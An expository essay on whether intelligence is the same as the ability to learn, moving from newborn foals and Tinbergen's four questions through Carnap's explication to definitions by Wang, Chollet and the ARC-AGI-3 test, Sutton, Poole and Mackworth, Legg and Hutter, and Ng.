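# Intelligence, Learning and the Choice of Actions

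## What the question asks

Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have never settled on one definition of intelligence. Much of the disagreement is about learning. Some define intelligence as the ability to learn, while others judge it only by whether a person, an animal or a machine does the right thing, however it came to do it. The difference hardly matters for many purposes, because people who learn fast also tend to get things right. But it matters for a newborn foal, which can run within hours of birth and has had almost no time to learn how.

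Human children take about a year to walk. A foal tries to rise within about ten minutes of birth, stands within an hour, usually after several failures, and first walks or runs within 90 minutes, according to Extension Horses' *Foal Behavior After Birth*, a guide for horse owners. But in the study *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development*, foals left alone with their mothers first stood between 16 and 111 minutes after birth. Some foals may already be galloping by six or seven hours, Amanda House, a veterinarian at the University of Florida, told the magazine The Horse.

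Someone who ties intelligence to learning has a reason to deny that the foal's running is intelligent, while someone who goes by results has a reason to call it intelligent, since the foal manages propulsion, balance and posture all at once. Others may reply that the word fits the foal but not its gait. They have a point, because a foal can learn plenty of things even if its running owes little to learning. We can therefore call the animal intelligent without saying the same of its running.

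### Four questions about one act

The question "how does the foal do it?" is difficult partly because it has several good, compatible answers. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), sorted such answers into four kinds in a 1963 paper on the aims of his field. As Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010) recount, he took three questions from the biologist Huxley, about a behaviour's causation, survival value and evolution, and added a fourth about its ontogeny, or development in the individual.

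Causation is about how the behaviour works now. Aerts, Mielke and colleagues (2023), in *Early Development of Locomotion in the Term Piglet Model*, set out the basic control scheme for voluntary walking. The brain sends a simple signal of varying strength to networks in the spinal cord called central pattern generators, which turn it into timed muscle contractions across all the joints of the limbs. Feedback can adjust both the brain's signal and the spinal pattern, and the resulting movement also depends on the body's weight and springiness. Causation also includes action selection, the process by which an agent settles on one of the actions open to it at a given moment. Action selection is needed to explain why a foal ran after its mother just then instead of lying down, since the spinal networks explain only how it runs.

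Learning belongs under development. Roughly defined, it is a lasting change in how a system acts, caused by its experience, that tends to improve its results. It is hard to measure how much learning contributes to a gait, but some of the best data come from piglets, which also walk soon after birth. Aerts and colleagues followed 25 piglets for four days. After correcting for body size, they found that the measures of gait stopped changing after about four hours and that the relative timing of the limbs did not change with age. *Does intrauterine crowding affect locomotor development?* describes that timing as innate in normal piglets.

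A foal's gait is less developed at birth. For *Development of interlimb coordination in young horses*, Nauwelaerts, Malone and Clayton filmed foals at pasture through their first month. The foals kept their feet on the ground for a larger share of each stride, which helps stability, and coordinated their limbs in more ways than the standard gaits allow. So the skill still changes after birth, but nerves mature and muscles grow whether or not an animal practises, and neither set of recordings separates growth from practice. Separating them would require keeping a foal from walking for a while and seeing whether its gait improved anyway.

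Even a clear effect of experience may not be learning. Rogers and Dittmer (2019), in *Does Juvenile Play Programme the Equine Musculoskeletal System?*, review experiments in which foals that got extra canter exercise grew larger and stronger leg bones, and the difference lasted into race training. The change lasts, comes from experience and probably helps the horse, but few people would call it learning. The rough definition does not make it obvious why not.

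Mammals take their first steps when the brain reaches a certain maturity, regardless of when the animal is born, and adult brain size predicts this timing well. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that large hoofed animals such as sheep and elk bear young that can run right after birth because their ancestors evolved longer pregnancies, not because their brains mature faster. If horses fit the same pattern, as seems likely, a foal can run soon after birth partly because it is born at a later stage of development.

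On the question of survival value, Rogers and Dittmer describe the horse as an animal that covers long distances at low to moderate speed and escapes predators in fast bursts. Definitions of intelligence by results are closest to this question, although survival is only one result someone might care about.

None of these answers settles the others. A complete map of the spinal networks would not show whether inheritance or practice wired them. Proof that inheritance wired them would not explain how the foal chooses what to do next, or settle the dispute over whether evolution did the learning in the foal's place. More than one answer can also apply to a single act. A newborn foal searches for the udder by instinct, but it does not know where the teat is and has to find out. It therefore searches somewhat at random where the mare's legs meet her body, at the front as well as the back.

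### Three claims about learning

People who say that intelligence and learning go together may have any of these in mind:

- Intelligence is the ability to learn (the identity claim).
- Whatever is intelligent must be able to learn (the requirement claim).
- Whatever is intelligent came about through learning (the origin claim).

Anyone who accepts the identity claim must also accept the requirement claim, but the reverse is not true. For example, a thermostat might learn, in a small way, when a household gets up and start the heating in time. Someone could still refuse to call it intelligent because intelligence also takes breadth, foresight or something else. That person would reject the identity claim but still accept the requirement claim.

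Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to play chess over millions of games and then fixes its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This frozen model will play every later game by the same rule, whatever happened in the earlier ones. If its play is intelligent, the requirement claim is false, but the origin claim could still be true, because learning produced the network. A defender of the requirement claim will answer that the intelligence was in the training and the frozen network is only the result. Chess is a clearer example than a chatbot because a frozen language model can get better at a task from examples in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is debatable whether it counts as learning in the relevant sense.

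The origin claim can also fail while the identity claim holds. If a programmer has written a learning program by hand but not yet run it, the program already has its full ability to learn. It is therefore intelligent by the identity claim, but it has learned nothing and no training produced it. If the programmer's having learned to program counted as part of the program's origin, a hammer would also come about through learning, because somebody learned to make hammers, and the origin claim would rule out almost nothing that people build.

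### A robot looking for its charger

The rest of the vocabulary comes mostly from artificial intelligence and can be explained with the example of a floor-cleaning robot that has a camera, a battery gauge and a charger somewhere in the flat.

The robot is an agent, which in the broadest usage means anything that receives observations and produces actions. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, defines an agent more narrowly, as something that observes its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The broad definition is safer for comparing definitions of intelligence because it doesn't assume that an agent has a purpose or succeeds. Under both definitions, the robot acts in a loop, in which it observes the hall, moves, observes what is there now, and moves again.

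Its policy is the rule that maps everything it has observed and done so far to its next action. In symbols,

a_t = π(o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t),

where o stands for an observation, a for an action, t for the present step and π for the policy. A policy can be very plain. An engineer might write: when the battery is below 20 percent, follow the right-hand wall until the camera picks up the charger's light. In a simple enough flat that works, and the robot has learned nothing.

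Alternatively the engineer can supply a reward, a number that tells a learning system how well it has just done. Say the robot gets 10 for reaching the charger and 0 if the battery dies on the way. Reinforcement learning means trying actions and shifting towards those that bring more reward. Suppose the robot stands in the hall, where it can turn left to the living room or right to the kitchen, and keeps an estimate of what each turn is worth, both 0 at first. After each trip it moves the estimate for the turn it took halfway towards the reward it got:

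new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate).

The charger is in the kitchen. After one right turn the estimate for "right" is 5, after two it is 7.5, and after three it is 8.75, so the robot now prefers the kitchen, even though it has no map of the flat. If the owner then moves the charger to the living room, the estimate for "right" falls to about 4.4 and then 2.2, but it never drops below the estimate for "left", which is still 0. A robot that always took the higher estimate would keep turning right forever. Such systems usually include some random exploration so that the robot sometimes tries the other way.

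In self-supervised learning, a system learns to predict hidden or future parts of its data, without rewards or human labels. Here the robot would guess its next camera image from the current image and the move it is about to make, compare the guess with the image that arrives, and correct itself. After a week of wandering, it may predict quite well that a right turn in the hall leads to kitchen tiles, but this training gives it no reason to go there.

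By then it has a world model, which is something inside a system that it can use to predict the results of possible actions. Planning is using a world model to work out what different sequences of actions would lead to, and choosing an action on that basis. If the robot has enough charge to travel eight metres, and works out that the route through the kitchen is six metres and the route through the living room is eleven, it turns right, towards the kitchen. If the charger moves, a robot that plans needs only the new position on its map, whereas the robot with two estimates needs several more trips. But if the map hasn't been updated, the robot that plans will choose a route to the wrong place.

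The engineer could also have loaded a finished floor plan into the robot. It would then plan without having learned anything, whereas the robot with the two estimates learned but did not plan. Someone who sees only one successful trip may be unable to tell these robots from each other or from the one that follows the wall.

### How to compare definitions

Molina reviewed the usual criteria for calling an artificial system intelligent, found circularity and a lack of consensus, and instead described what such systems typically have. His list includes learning, along with rational action, autonomy and the ability to explain conclusions. This description is useful for engineers, but it does not help anyone decide between two rival definitions.

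The philosopher Rudolf Carnap dealt with cases like this by explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. He explained the method most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) gives the example of hardness, which mineralogists, following Mohs, defined by scratching tests. The first step is to say which use of the word is at issue, by giving clear cases. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, wanted an exact concept of truth for "true" as in "true sentence", not as in "true friend". The second step is to propose a replacement, and Carnap gave four tests for judging it.

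- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Considerable differences are allowed.
- **Exactness.** Explicit rules fix how to use the new concept and connect it to other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** Many general laws or theorems can be stated with it.
- **Simplicity.** Of two candidates that do well on the other tests, the simpler is better, and this covers the laws as well as the definition.

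Carnap's own example was "fish". In the everyday sense he had in mind, a fish was roughly any animal that lives in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis* and Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". The new concept is less similar to the old one because it excludes whales, which had been clear cases of fish, but biologists can say far more that is true of every *piscis* than of every fish in the everyday sense. The tests also identify definitions that are exact but useless, such as defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives this example and applies the tests to six definitions of intelligence.

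All four are matters of degree, and no replacement is the single correct one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses. But one definition can be better than another for a given purpose. Sometimes the old word covers two concepts that need separate replacements. Carnap thought this was true of "probability", which can mean how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis or how often something happens in the long run. "Intelligence" could well cover two concepts too, one for what an agent can come to do and another for what it can already do.

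The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication does not solve a philosophical problem but changes the subject. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing is lost if they disappear once the terms are exact. Strawson's worry has some force for intelligence. Someone who wonders about the foal could receive an exact and fruitful definition that answers a different question from theirs. The similarity test guards against this only weakly, because Carnap lets the new concept differ a great deal from the everyday one, so it matters a good deal whether the definition is fruitful. Anyone who proposes a definition on which no frozen chess program is intelligent, however well it plays, should show that the definition supports general statements that the everyday word could not, as zoologists did when they stopped classing whales as fish.

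## Definitions that equate intelligence with learning

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked a group of well-known psychologists how they defined intelligence and printed their answers as a symposium. Walter Dearborn called it the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. Stephen Colvin thought people have it to the extent that they have learned, or can learn, to adjust to their environment. Edward Thorndike defined it by results, as the power of good responses from the point of view of truth. Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", a definition Chen quotes in discussing the view that intelligence is efficiency in learning.

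Woodrow's phrase simply equates intelligence with learning, and it fits much ordinary usage. As Chen notes, people more often call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing a lot. The phrase also gives a sensible answer about people in the past. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Khurram Javed asked whether people a thousand years ago were as intelligent as people today. They knew far less, but they could presumably have learned modern skills if exposed to modern culture. They would count as less intelligent if intelligence were judged only by the skills people already have.

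But Woodrow didn't specify which capacities count, how quickly someone has to acquire them, or how much help they may start with. Later definitions in this family differ mostly on these three points.

### Adapting without enough knowledge

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By "insufficient" he means that the system has limited memory and computing power, must respond in time, and may face tasks nobody prepared it for. Under this definition a pocket calculator isn't intelligent, however fast it is, because it has a complete procedure for every sum it will get.

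In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang contrasts adaptive systems with "instinctive" ones, which always solve the same problem in the same way. He suggests plotting what a system can do against time. An instinctive system gives a flat line, however capable it is, while an adaptive system gives a line that changes, and the slope of that line indicates the system's intelligence. The cleaning robot that follows the right-hand wall gives a flat line. The robot that improves its two estimates gives a rising one, even in the early days when it reaches the charger less often than the wall-following robot.

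But the slope can't be the whole definition. A chess champion who has stopped improving has a slope of zero, and a good teacher makes anyone's slope steeper. Wang himself holds that an intelligent system only tries to adapt and may fail, so it can be intelligent with no upward slope. It seems better to treat the slope as a sign of intelligence that depends heavily on the circumstances.

Wang does not treat "intelligent" as praise. Where the environment never changes, or changes in a predictable cycle, he expects an instinctive system to be more stable and efficient, and he thinks flexibility can only make things worse. His position is consistent, but it requires him to call an adaptive system more intelligent than a fixed one even when both meet only familiar problems and the fixed one solves more of them.

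Wang also claims that problem-solving and learning are closely linked in people, because babies start out with similar abilities and differ later mainly in how much they have learned. He says the two need not be linked in computers, because an engineer can build in what a person would have to learn. He is clearly right about computers, but he offers no data for the claim about people, and the evidence on it is mixed.

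### Chollet's measure

The AI researcher François Chollet also distinguishes skill from learning. A developer can give a system almost any skill by writing knowledge into it or by letting it practise for long enough, so a high score at chess or Go may be due more to the developer's effort than to the system. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge and practice into skill at new tasks.

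His formula uses a measure of information. H(s) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when it gets r for free. If r already contains most of s, the second number is small. With the notation slightly simplified, the intelligence of a system over a set of tasks is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C p_C · GD / (P + E) ].

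The terms are:

- θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving task T, and ω_T is the value of reaching it. The evaluator chooses both.
- C is a curriculum, meaning the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to θ_T, and p_C is the probability of each. A system that gets there half the time therefore gets about half the score.
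- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS_0)] / H(Sol). Sol is the shortest program that reaches θ_T in the final test, and IS_0 is the system at the start.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information that training offers and that is still new to the system: E = Σ_t [H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t)] / H(Sol). IS_t is the system at step t, and data_t is what it receives then.
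- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training: GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS_0) / H(Sol).

Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive of these, and Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. Suppose a system has to label points as true or false, and it learns in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule fails when the test includes −0.1, which is true. The rule discarded the positions of the training points, which mattered in the test. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled −0.1 correctly, because it is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

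Suppose two systems become equally good at a game, one after ten games and the other after a million. The shortest good-enough program is 1,000 bits long and both systems start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. Let θ and ω be 1 and GD be 0.4, and assume both systems succeed every time. The fast system gets the missing 800 bits from its ten games, so its E is 0.8. The slow system fails to absorb most of the information in each game, so the same information counts again when it appears in the next game. If this adds up to 8,000 bits over the million games, its E is 8.

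| System | GD | P | E | Score: GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from ten games | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Needs a million games | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Has the whole solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fast system scores only about eight times as high, although the slow one played 100,000 times as many games, because E measures relevant new information, not the number of games. If the fast system played another 999,990 games after it had learned everything, its score would stay at 0.40. Assuming equal GD also favours the slow system. A million games probably cover nearly every kind of position, which leaves less to generalise to. With a GD of 0.1, the slow system's score would be about 0.01.

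In the last row, Chollet disagrees with anyone who judges intelligence by results. A program with the solution built in may play as well as the other two, yet it scores zero. Chollet accepts this and attributes skill to the program that a system produces, and intelligence to whatever produced it. But the zero follows from how he defined his terms, so it isn't evidence that intelligence requires learning. The formula makes the identity claim exact, but the reasons to accept that claim must come from elsewhere, such as the general laws that Carnap's test of fruitfulness requires.

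The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because no procedure can calculate H for every string, so anyone who wants a number has to approximate it. Chollet says he wants a definition researchers can act on and isn't offering the one true definition. The speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, find that reasonable but doubt that efficiency in acquiring skills covers the whole everyday notion of intelligence.

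### From the formula to a test

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds tests based on this idea that are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest test, a set of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to find out what these actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

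The system scores (h/a)² on a level, where h is the number of actions a typical good human player needs and a is the number the system needs. Credit for beating the human is capped. A system that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. The human figure comes from members of the public who had never seen the game. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. The foundation's claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some newcomers solved each game, although many players failed at some.

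*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, treats efficiency in actions as the same thing as efficiency in learning. The two are close, because a player who wastes few moves has probably understood the game early. But an action count doesn't account separately for priors, and it leaves out any thinking between moves. The foundation tries to hold priors constant by designing games that rely only on basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and purposeful movement, and by keeping 110 of the 135 games private.

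The foundation believes that recent models had trained, intentionally or not, on material very similar to its two earlier tests. Its evidence includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct number code for the puzzles' colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned one. In Chollet's terms, P had gone up without anyone measuring it, so the higher score looked like higher intelligence.

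When the new test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The foundation tested all of them without a harness, which is software built around a model to help it with a task, for instance by managing what stays in its context.

A harness can greatly change a model's score. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that a team at Duke University had built. The harness let the model write short programs to retrieve what it needed from the record of its earlier moves. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

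The same network scored 0.0% and then 97.1%, so the whole gain came from the software around it. Chollet's formalism makes it fairly clear what the test measured, because it assigns intelligence to a whole system, including its stored state and the procedure that updates that state after each step. Software that controls what a model keeps from earlier turns is part of that procedure. The two figures are therefore scores for two systems that share a network, not for the network alone.

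It is harder to say whether the better system is more intelligent or just better prepared. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so a full record of a game soon becomes too long for a model to process at once. A harness that manages this record would help with any long task, and human players can also remember earlier moves. But if the harness contains strategies specific to these games, its designers have supplied priors.

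The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the full public set to see how well they carried over to new games. The harnesses helped enormously on some games and not at all on others. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from such results that specially engineered harnesses don't measure general progress. A further check would be to run a harness unchanged on long, unfamiliar tasks unlike these games. If it still helped, it would be reasonable to count it as part of an intelligent system.

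### Speed of adaptation as the goal

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also want the field to aim at learning. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

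Part of their motive is to get rid of the term "artificial general intelligence", which they consider confused. They argue that human intelligence is specialised for tasks that mattered in evolution, and that it seems general to people only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these.

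They also argue that definitions based on learning are easier to use, because one can measure how quickly a system adapts instead of keeping an ever-growing list of tests for what it can do. This seems too optimistic, since one still has to choose the new tasks on which to measure speed, and a system may adapt quickly to some and slowly to others. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the range to tasks with "utility" but don't define that word, which makes the choice harder.

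Goldfeder and colleagues describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, apart from his use of the word "general" and his reliance on human performance as a yardstick. A more important difference here is that starting with a lot of relevant knowledge lowers a system's score on Chollet's measure but usually makes the system adapt faster. They want systems to get broad knowledge from self-supervised learning, and to have world models to plan with, so that they can adapt quickly afterwards.

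Suppose two systems reach expert level at reading a new kind of medical scan. One takes an hour after years of training on other images, and the other takes a day with almost no prior training. The first adapts faster, but the second may well score higher on Chollet's formula. A hospital would want the first, while a researcher comparing learning methods would look at the second, and it isn't clear that a single word should describe what both are looking for.

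### A world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that a system has to keep learning for as long as it acts. His argument rests on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which they set out fully in the interview with Sequoia Capital. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation. It can still be good for the small part of the world where the agent finds itself, but nobody knows beforehand which part that will be. The agent therefore has to keep adjusting what it knows.

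In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of a new employee who learns the clients' preferences and how the company works. Sutton replied that nobody could have given the person all this knowledge in advance, and that the same is true of machines. He sees large language models as based on the hope that a system can know everything beforehand and so won't need to learn during its life.

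Sutton endorses John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which doesn't mention learning. He thinks learning matters because agents can't achieve much without it in a world like ours. This argument supports a practical version of the requirement claim but has no bearing on the identity claim. It also doesn't apply in a small enough world. For example, a fixed table of moves plays noughts and crosses perfectly, and nothing that happens in a game could improve it.

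Patel mainly objected that a large language model could be the starting point, with learning from experience added on top. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. Javed takes a milder position in the later interview. He accepts any amount of training before release and objects only that the weights stop changing afterwards.

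Patel also pointed out that models already adjust within a conversation. Javed grants that new context changes a model's state, but doesn't think that is enough. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing something that had been true for decades.

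The disagreement is about how much a system can adapt by using notes and context, and for how long, before its weights have to change. This question remains open even if the big world hypothesis is true, because an agent with fixed weights and a large, well-organised memory might keep up with changes in the part of the world it deals with.

Continued learning can also cause catastrophic forgetting. Javed explains that simply updating a whole network on each new example damages what the network already knew. Sutton calls the problem curable. He proposes giving each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding new random units for training to work on. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems of this kind. They therefore have a stake in the claim, and a working system would be better evidence for it than their confidence.

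The interviewers objected that self-driving cars can train mostly in simulation and then work on real roads. Javed answered that engineers had to build the simulator, notice where it differed from real roads and correct it, probably several times. So the engineers learned plenty from the real world during the project, and whether that counts as the system's own learning depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

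### Do quick learners score higher?

If intelligence is the capacity to learn, and intelligence tests measure it at all well, people with high scores should improve more when they practise. Woodrow himself came to doubt this. In *The Ability to Learn* (1946), he drew on experiments in which people practised simple tasks over many sessions, and compared their gains with their test scores. The correlations were small and often close to zero. Gains on one task were also only weakly related to gains on another. He concluded that the intelligence that the tests measure is not the ability to learn, and that no single general ability to learn exists.

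The lack of a general learning ability is a more serious problem for the identity claim than the weak correlation with test scores, which could be due to flaws in the tests. If people who improve quickly at sums are no more likely than others to improve quickly at anagrams, there is no overall answer to how well a person learns.

Woodrow's evidence has a weakness, however. A gain is a final score minus a first score, so errors in the first score distort it. Someone whose true level is 50 might score 45 on a bad day and 60 after practice, which makes a gain of 10 look like 15. Someone who scores above their true level on the first day seems to learn less than they did. People who are good at a simple task from the start also have little room to improve. Both effects can hide a real link between ability and learning.

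Later work with harder learning tasks did find a link. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009), in *Associative Learning Predicts Intelligence Above and Beyond Working Memory and Processing Speed*, measured how well students learned new associations between items instead of how much they improved at a familiar task. Those who learned better tended to have higher general intelligence, even after allowing for working memory and processing speed. So Woodrow's result probably doesn't hold for every kind of learning. But two separate abilities that support each other could also be correlated, so the correlation doesn't show that learning and intelligence are the same thing.

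In *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate* (2023), Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues analysed 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets on students from elementary school to college. The students worked through online exercises in mathematics, science and languages that gave help after mistakes. The researchers estimated each student's starting level and learning rate, which is the improvement with each further chance to practise the same skill.

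Students began at very different levels, about 55% correct in the lower half of a class and 75% in the upper half, although they had all had access to the same lectures and readings. Their learning rates were remarkably similar. A typical student gained about 0.1 in log-odds per practice opportunity, or roughly 2.5 percentage points. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.)

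At that rate, a student who starts at 55% needs about twelve opportunities to reach 80%, and one who starts at 75% needs about three. Both learn at the same rate and differ only in where they started, but a teacher who looked only at how soon each finished would conclude that the second learns four times as fast. Chollet separates priors from experience to avoid this kind of mistake.

The study does not show that people are equally good at learning in general. It did not measure intelligence, so we can't tell from it whether quick learners are more intelligent. The differences in starting level may themselves come from learning, since some students may have learned more from the same lecture or in earlier years. The exercises also broke each subject into small skills and corrected errors immediately, which learners often have to do for themselves. Differences in learning speed could be much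 larger when people have to work out what to practise.

Part of the similarity in students' learning rates could also come from the statistical method. Each student gives a limited number of right and wrong answers on any one skill, which makes individual rates hard to estimate, and models of this type compensate by pulling the estimates towards the average. A good check is to simulate students whose true rates differ by a known amount and see whether the model recovers the difference.

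This evidence counts against Wang's claim that problem-solving and learning are closely linked in people, at least for practice on well-defined skills. Whether it also counts against equating intelligence with learning depends on what "learning" means. If it means the rate of gain from guided practice, people seem to differ too little in it to explain the large differences in what they can do. If it means making sense of something new with little help, the evidence neither refutes nor proves that intelligence is learning.

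### Children, memorisers and crossing curves

Chen has several objections to defining intelligence as learning efficiency. The most striking is that many studies find that children learn better than adults, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up, which hardly anyone believes.

Correcting for what adults already know would lower their scores further, at least on Chollet's formula, because adults have more priors. A better reply is that the comparison has to cover the same wide range of tasks for children and adults. A five-year-old may pick up an accent faster than any adult, but no curriculum will teach most five-year-olds to do calculus or draft a contract. Each task that a child cannot learn to the required level adds zero to the child's average. Whether adults then score higher depends on the choice of tasks, which Chollet leaves to the evaluator.

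One could also accept part of Chen's conclusion. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is largely acquired knowledge. Average scores on tests of fluid intelligence fall over adult life, but they rise throughout childhood, so they do not support ranking a five-year-old above a 25-year-old.

Chen adds that computers can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, so by this definition they would already be far more intelligent than people. This objection works against a definition based on raw speed, and it may be a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues. It is weak against Chollet, because a task that only requires repeating stored items has no generalisation difficulty and so adds nothing to the score. Chen also describes Chollet as assuming unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's formula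 penalises a system for the relevant information it needs, and he warns that unlimited experience can produce skill without intelligence.

The objection about learning curves is harder to answer. Suppose Anna reaches 90% at some task after 10 hours and 95% after 40, while Ben needs 20 hours to reach 90% but only 25 to reach 95%. Chen asks which of them is more intelligent, and says that the definition wrongly presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't presuppose that, because it fixes a level of skill and counts the experience needed to reach it. But the ranking then depends on the level chosen, since Anna is ahead at 90% and Ben at 95%, and Chollet calls this threshold subjective. Averaging over many thresholds would give a single ranking, but someone would have to decide how much each level of skill is worth, and people who want a quick beginner will weight the levels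 differently from people who want an eventual expert.

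## Definitions by what a system achieves

Anna and Ben are hard to rank because their learning curves could be compared at many different points. This is less of a problem if we look only at what each of them can do today. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took this approach when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition Sutton endorses. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter quote it as one of several definitions close to their own.

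The words "computational part" exclude strength, speed and equipment. A cleaning robot with bigger wheels reaches its charger sooner, but nobody would call it more intelligent for that. One could test the computational part by keeping the robot's body and the flat the same, swapping the control program, and counting how often the robot reaches the charger. The test is harder to apply to a foal, because its springy legs do some of the balancing that a stiff-legged robot would have to compute.

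Poole and Mackworth (2026) exclude learning from their definition of intelligence. Their talk, *The Essence of Intelligence is Appropriate Action*, is subtitled "not thinking, reasoning, learning or language", and one of their conclusions is that people judge agents by their actions. They say an agent should take the action with the highest expected value, which it can find by learning from a lot of experience, by planning with a model of the world, or by doing both. An agent that finds the right action without learning is therefore no less intelligent. Their earlier definition did include learning. In *Computational Intelligence*, the 1998 textbook they wrote with Randy Goebel, an intelligent agent also "learns from experience" (quoted in Legg and Hutter).

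Poole and Mackworth still think agents need to learn a great deal, and they illustrate this with made-up figures about a hepatitis vaccine. In their example, 2.8% of all people have hepatitis, but 9.8% of vaccinated people do. The rate is higher among vaccinated people because nearly all of them live where hepatitis is common, and the overall rate would fall to 1.0% if doctors vaccinated everyone. Someone who saw only the first two figures might wrongly conclude that the vaccine is harmful. Poole and Mackworth conclude that an agent can't learn the effects of actions from observation alone and has to act in the world to find out. This is slightly too strong, because someone who already knew that location affects both vaccination and illness could correct for it using ordinary records. But they would have to get that knowledge somehow, so, as in Sutton's argument, learning may often be necessary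 in practice even though the definition leaves it out.

Definitions based on results must also account for luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Players who say yes get the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes, so only a player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is about taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, whatever happens in a particular case. Most definitions based on results therefore use expected or average success.

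### Producing more of the same

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, argues directly that intelligence doesn't require learning. Ng defines it as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce further examples of the same concept. The formal version uses a set F of judges, which may be people or programs. Each judge f gives every item a score between 0 and 1, and a rule σ, such as taking the average, combines the scores. If S is the set of original examples and Ŝ the set of new ones, then

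Δ = largest value over all f in F of | σ(scores f gives to S) − σ(scores f gives to Ŝ) |.

The system is intelligent with respect to the concept, to within a tolerance ε, if Δ is no greater than ε.

One of Ng's examples is a program that draws pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Suppose human judges give genuine frames an average of 0.92 for looking like Ghibli and the program's pictures 0.88, while a software detector gives the genuine frames 0.95 and the program's pictures 0.70. The differences are 0.04 and 0.25, and Δ is the larger one. The program passes if ε is 0.3 and fails if ε is 0.1. With only the human judges, it would pass in both cases.

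For Ng, intelligence is always relative to a concept. Pigeons can't speak, but they are intelligent at classifying images of breast tissue, which they did with up to 95% accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training. Ng also argues that intelligence doesn't require learning, using the example of a language model that reliably answers some type of problem. Ng considers the model clearly incapable of learning if its weights are fixed and its computation is fully deterministic, but still intelligent at those problems. Ng instead associates learning with a change in Δ.

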